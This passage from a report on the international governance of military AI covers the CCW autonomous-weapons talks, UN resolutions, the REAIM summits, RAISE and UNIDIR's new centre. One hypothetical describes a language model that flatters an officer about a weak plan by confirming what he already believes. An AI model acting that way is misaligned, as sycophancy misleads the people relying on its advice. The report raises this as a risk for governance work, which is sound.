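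In January, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing from the draft, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. The ICRC later noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make the final text. In its view, the experts mostly confirmed general principles of law and failed to agree on specific prohibitions. Holland Michel's work suggests one reason why such a ban is hard to write. If every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in operation, states must decide how much unpredictability is too much.

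Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report significantly watered down, but thought it left the door open for stronger action in November.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Delegates had three proposals for the experts' next mandate. One came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, who sought a compromise on timing.

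| Text | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

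Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is about three quarters of the number of CCW parties, but it was not enough under the consensus rule.

Some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" as a compromise, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts must now set out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, how states should put it into practice, and whether it needs further development. Their 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's account of the adopted text.

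The group must now draft the instrument itself, whereas its previous mandate only required it to formulate elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed the result as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

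Campaigners were much less satisfied. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate set out no clear path to a binding treaty, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described it as two more years of delay. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Critics fear that armed forces will adopt these weapons widely before any rules exist. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already in use in a few places, though not yet on a large scale.

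The result keeps open the outcome that the sceptical states prefer. The United States did not get an explicitly non-binding document or its longer timetable, but it accepted no duty to negotiate a treaty. Its argument about flexibility has some merit, since a treaty that defines today's technology too narrowly could soon be out of date. States could reduce that risk by writing rules about human control and effects instead of particular software. Voluntary guidelines are flexible, but a government can abandon them as easily as it can update them.

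Some campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for this. Willing states have done it before, negotiating the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the convention. A similar treaty could be stronger and come sooner, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. For this reason, Japan has stressed the need to include countries with advanced technology. But staying in the CCW would not solve the problem by itself, because a protocol also binds only the states that accept it.

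The expert group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. A single government can still block the group from recommending a binding protocol in its 2028 report.

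## How should states govern military AI beyond autonomous weapons?

In June 2026, Persi Paoli told UNIDIR that many forums on AI concentrate on innovation, economic growth, digital governance or human rights, and leave military uses to specialised settings. He wanted the two kinds of forum to learn from each other, because many of the most advanced practices in testing, risk management and accountability are emerging outside the security field. Geiss added that the goal was better coordination rather than a single framework.

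### Two tracks that rarely meet

The UN helped create this gap. The General Assembly adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it took up military AI in 2024, according to UNODA. When it set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2025, it limited both to non-military uses. Similarly, only a handful of national AI strategies have a section on defence, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a list of UNIDIR's publications.

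Two years before the interview, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) warned in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that governments and companies had no established global framework for working together on AI in defence.

A hypothetical case shows the harm this gap can cause. A company discovers that its language model tends to confirm whatever the user already believes, and a health regulator requires hospitals to test for the problem. An army buys a similar model through a contractor and never hears about the problem, so an officer under pressure gets a flattering answer about a weak plan. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, described this danger at a UNIDIR session in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

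There are also good reasons to keep military and civilian AI talks separate. Governments keep much of what they know about their military systems secret, so a joint forum might learn little about them and make slower progress on civilian issues. A country that wants AI for its clinics gains nothing by waiting for the United States and Russia to agree on targeting software. Civilian talks are already difficult. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had both objected to the draft.

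Having many forums can be useful. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, argues that one forum can work on technical standards while another handles political negotiation, as long as they coordinate. This is a strong argument against merging the tracks, but it doesn't rule out the exchange of methods that Persi Paoli proposed. That exchange will probably be uneven, because it is easier for companies to publish how they test civilian models than for armies to publish how military ones failed.

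### What armed forces use AI for

Sarah Grand-Clément examined these wider uses in a 2023 UNIDIR report, *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*. Unal and Richard (2024) describe many of them in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office. AI can detect troop movements early, advise commanders, spot cyber intrusions and adapt training to individual soldiers. It can also help with logistics and warn peacekeepers of threats to local people. Armed forces may also use it to simulate a crisis, although Unal and Richard noted that nobody yet knew how useful such simulations would be.

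US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. A system that helps people find targets but does not attack them would probably fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though its mistakes could kill civilians.

The kind of technology used in military AI can also help protect people. In a project on Darfur, Amnesty International combined AI with the work of 29,000 volunteers to search satellite images for signs of conflict. Software that finds burnt villages for a human rights group is similar to software that finds vehicles for an air force, so rules for military AI have to cover how people use a system as well as what it can do.

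Even logistics software can affect relations between states. Suppose a program predicts that a brigade near a border will soon run short of fuel and recommends sending convoys early. The brigade avoids a shortage, but the neighbouring state sees the convoys and suspects an attack. This can happen even when no weapon is involved and the forecast is good.

Unal and Richard also point out that armed groups may accept much less accurate and reliable systems than a regular army would. Rules that only govern what states buy would therefore miss part of the danger.

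### The summits and the US declaration

The REAIM summits are a diplomatic forum dedicated to military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in September 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Governments, military personnel, companies and researchers attend. The summits produce recommendations without legal force. Even so, Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states at the Spanish summit signed them.

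UNIDIR facilitated regional consultations before the second and third summits, and Persi Paoli and Afina wrote their 2024 brief partly to prepare for the Seoul summit. The summit process also produced the Global Commission, whose experts included Persi Paoli. The Commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025 after 18 months of work, according to HCSS, its secretariat.

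The United States separately issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. States that endorse it make political commitments on how their armed forces develop and use AI, but take on no treaty obligations. Afina and Persi Paoli noted in 2024 that a growing number of states had endorsed it. In its 2025 road map, UNIDIR credited both the summits and the declaration with raising awareness and preparing the way for action at the UN.

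Since then, the United States has turned against the UN process. It co-sponsored the October 2024 draft resolution, the General Assembly's first on military AI, but opposed the follow-up a year later and stayed away from the June 2026 talks in Geneva. The declaration seems unlikely to gain many new supporters while the United States, which wrote it, avoids the wider discussion.

### Three years at the General Assembly

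The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the UN General Assembly. They wanted better global agreements on questions such as who is responsible when AI makes a mistake (Government of the Netherlands, 2024, *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*). The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved their text in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

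The full Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 79/239. The resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, without requiring them to change any system or policy. The Secretary-General then asked governments and others for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons.

In March 2025 Persi Paoli and Afina published a briefing note to help states write their submissions to the Secretary-General, whose June 2025 report summarised them. The note gave background, points to consider and suggested reading, including UNIDIR's own research. It may well have shaped some submissions, especially from governments without specialists, but nobody has shown how many states used it.

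The second resolution, 80/58, passed the First Committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5. The resolution calls for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states, international organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry.

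A more demanding resolution adopted at the same session had less support. It called for humans to keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The text also referred to the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have lost it some votes. Still, states seem much more willing to discuss military AI than to accept a specific limit on it.

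### The Geneva exchanges

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Much of the agenda covered the stages of an AI system's life, from the first decisions about data through testing, use and sale to withdrawal from service. Delegates also discussed help for countries with less expertise, existing proposals for rules, and the format of any future talks, according to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

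This approach broadens the debate to include what happens before and after a military uses an AI system. A commander may be unable to correct a problem that began years earlier, and an army might sell an old system to a buyer who doesn't know its history.

Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement. India's ambassador said that responsibility for decisions on force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported, and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. These demands can conflict, since wider access could help poorer states defend themselves but also spread systems that they lack the staff to test.

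The proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. According to Klare, participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

Early that November, the Korean Culture and Information Service (2026) announced in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the UN had adopted the sponsors' resolution for a third year. The announcement probably refers to the committee vote, since the full Assembly voted in December in both previous years. Its keywords include "structured dialogue", which suggests that the sponsors want more regular talks.

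The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum, but warns that the patchwork of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers will make this difficult. Such a forum would be close to the UN process that Persi Paoli and his colleagues recommended in their 2025 road map. It could keep Russia and China in talks with smaller states, though attendance is voluntary and a major power can easily stay away, as the United States did in June.

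### RAISE and the case for including companies

RAISE, the roundtable that UNIDIR runs with Microsoft, is based on the idea that governments cannot govern military AI well without the people who build it. Afina and Persi Paoli point out that much of the research and investment is in private companies. Engineers can tell diplomats whether a proposed rule is technically possible, and companies that help write a rule may be more willing to follow it. Academics and civil society groups are supposed to add independent evidence and public scrutiny.

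According to UNIDIR (2024), RAISE first met in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, with participants mainly from industry and research and a few government representatives. UNIDIR's *RAISE* publicly lists 26 members, including Persi Paoli and Afina. Two are from Microsoft, and others work at Tsinghua University, Russia's Diplomatic Academy, the ICRC and Kenya's defence ministry, so the group includes people whose governments rarely agree. Members do not have to take a common position. The list names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although some members have chosen not to appear on it.

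The participants chose six priority areas, and the 2024 brief by Afina and Persi Paoli added recommendations:

| Priority area | Examples of what the brief proposes |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base | A regularly updated lexicon of terms and a list of risks |
| Trust building | "Red lines" based on evidence, and legal rules turned into technical requirements |
| Human element | A study of how people influence a system throughout its life |
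| Data practices | Standards that others can verify, and repeated legal and human rights reviews |
| Life cycle management | Guidelines for buying systems and for retiring them |
| Destabilisation | Work on what "stability" means and what protects it |

One of the more useful proposals is to repeat legal reviews, because an update or new training can change an AI system. A review from two years ago may no longer describe the system in use. The brief does not specify how large a change should trigger a new review, which matters because some developers update their software frequently.

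RAISE is also the setting for the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which brings together diplomats, military officers, companies and researchers. At the first conference, in 2025, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, said it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset, according to UN News' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. David Sully, head of the London AI company Advai, supported regulation but said nobody wanted to address how to police it internationally, since AI-guided weapons lack the forensic signatures of nuclear arms. UNIDIR planned another conference for 2026, which it still described in mid-June as upcoming.

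### Does industry have too much influence?

Companies have interests of their own. Arnaud Valli of the defence company Comand AI told the 2025 conference that "we look for profitability as well". At the UNIDIR session that June, George Aden Maggett, an Egyptian supreme court judge, asked who would answer for harm when powerful companies in rich countries supply systems that affect people in poorer ones. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a RAISE member, doubted that companies would open up algorithms they regard as valuable property.

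Microsoft's possible influence on RAISE deserves particular scrutiny because the company is its founding partner, supplies two of its members and helps fund the programme that runs it. These ties don't show that Microsoft changed any conclusion. Some of the 2024 recommendations would suit a technology company, such as making countries' regulations compatible to reduce costs, but others could be expensive for one, including outside monitoring of compliance and enforcement.

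Afina and Persi Paoli's brief is too optimistic in suggesting that irresponsible companies could lose government customers, who need lawful systems. That may happen in peacetime, when buyers can run long tests. But a government at war may care more about speed, and a small state may be unable to tell a careful supplier from a careless one. Companies should therefore provide evidence about what is technically possible, while governments decide the rules and pay for independent tests.

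There is little evidence that RAISE has changed policy. The Geneva agenda covered shared terminology and the life cycle of AI systems, both of which RAISE had made priorities in 2024. But by then many others were using the same ideas, and the agenda cited the Assembly's resolutions as the source of the life cycle stages. Persi Paoli and Afina had also contributed to a conference held by UNODA and South Korea in December 2023, so they were talking to the future organisers before RAISE existed. Some influence is therefore plausible, but it is hard to separate from that of everyone else in a fairly small field.

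### Tools for governments

UNIDIR has also worked on national policy, which a government can set without waiting for others. A ministry writing its first defence policy can find examples in the AI Policy Portal, though a published policy is weak evidence of how an army behaves.

In October 2024, Afina produced guidelines for governments that want to write a national strategy on AI in security and defence. They cover what a strategy should contain and how to prepare, adopt, carry out and review it. UNIDIR released them as a draft so that governments and others could comment. A strategy could, for example, make one ministry responsible for approving new systems and require the armed forces to report failures to it. The ministry would need money and trained staff to check the systems it approves.

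UNIDIR learns what different governments need through regional consultations. South Korea and the Netherlands organised five in 2024 with partners such as Chile, Kenya and Singapore, and UNIDIR's report on them identified six points of agreement and five main disagreements. Spain joined as an organiser for five more in 2025. Afina's report on these covers how states might put their principles into practice, including how to respond to incidents and manage crises. The meetings can include governments that would otherwise have little say before a summit, but after two rounds, most states at the Spanish summit still declined to sign its recommendations.

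Training may have a smaller but more reliable effect. In June 2026, 33 women diplomats from 32 countries and a regional organisation spent a week learning about AI and the law of war and practising decisions in tabletop exercises, according to UNIDIR (2026). More than 200 people from 100 countries had applied.

### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchanges, UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Persi Paoli spoke at a briefing before the launch, which UNIDIR hosted with Switzerland and Pakistan. The centre brings together the institute's existing AI work and adds a Forum through which states and others can take part, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026). Persi Paoli described its work as research, dialogue and practical help.

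His research priorities were the spread of dangerous capabilities, the links between AI and fields such as cyber security and biosecurity, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. He had already examined the link with cyber security in *Exploring the AI-ICT Security Nexus* (2024), an infographic study written with his colleague Samuele Dominioni. The study sorts uses of AI by whether they occur outside a network, at its edge or inside it during a cyber intrusion. An attacker might use AI to write a convincing email to an employee, then to find a weak point in the network's defences, and finally to search for valuable files. Defenders can also use AI at each stage, for example to notice unusual activity by someone already inside the network.

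Agentic AI makes this harder to govern because a single system could carry out all three stages with little human direction. It also makes military and civilian AI harder to tell apart, since the same agent could test a company's defences or attack a power grid.

Biosecurity raises a similar problem, since a model that helps scientists design medicines might also help someone make a weapon. The Geneva agenda included lessons from the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which ban the weapons while allowing peaceful research. The treaties offer a precedent for rules based on purpose, but a government still has to find out what people are using a model for, and much of that information belongs to the companies that run it.

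Persi Paoli also wanted the centre to work more closely with industry, produce guidance on national strategies, and compile a lexicon of AI security. UNIDIR had promised a lexicon in the 2024 RAISE brief, and two years later he still described it as a future product.
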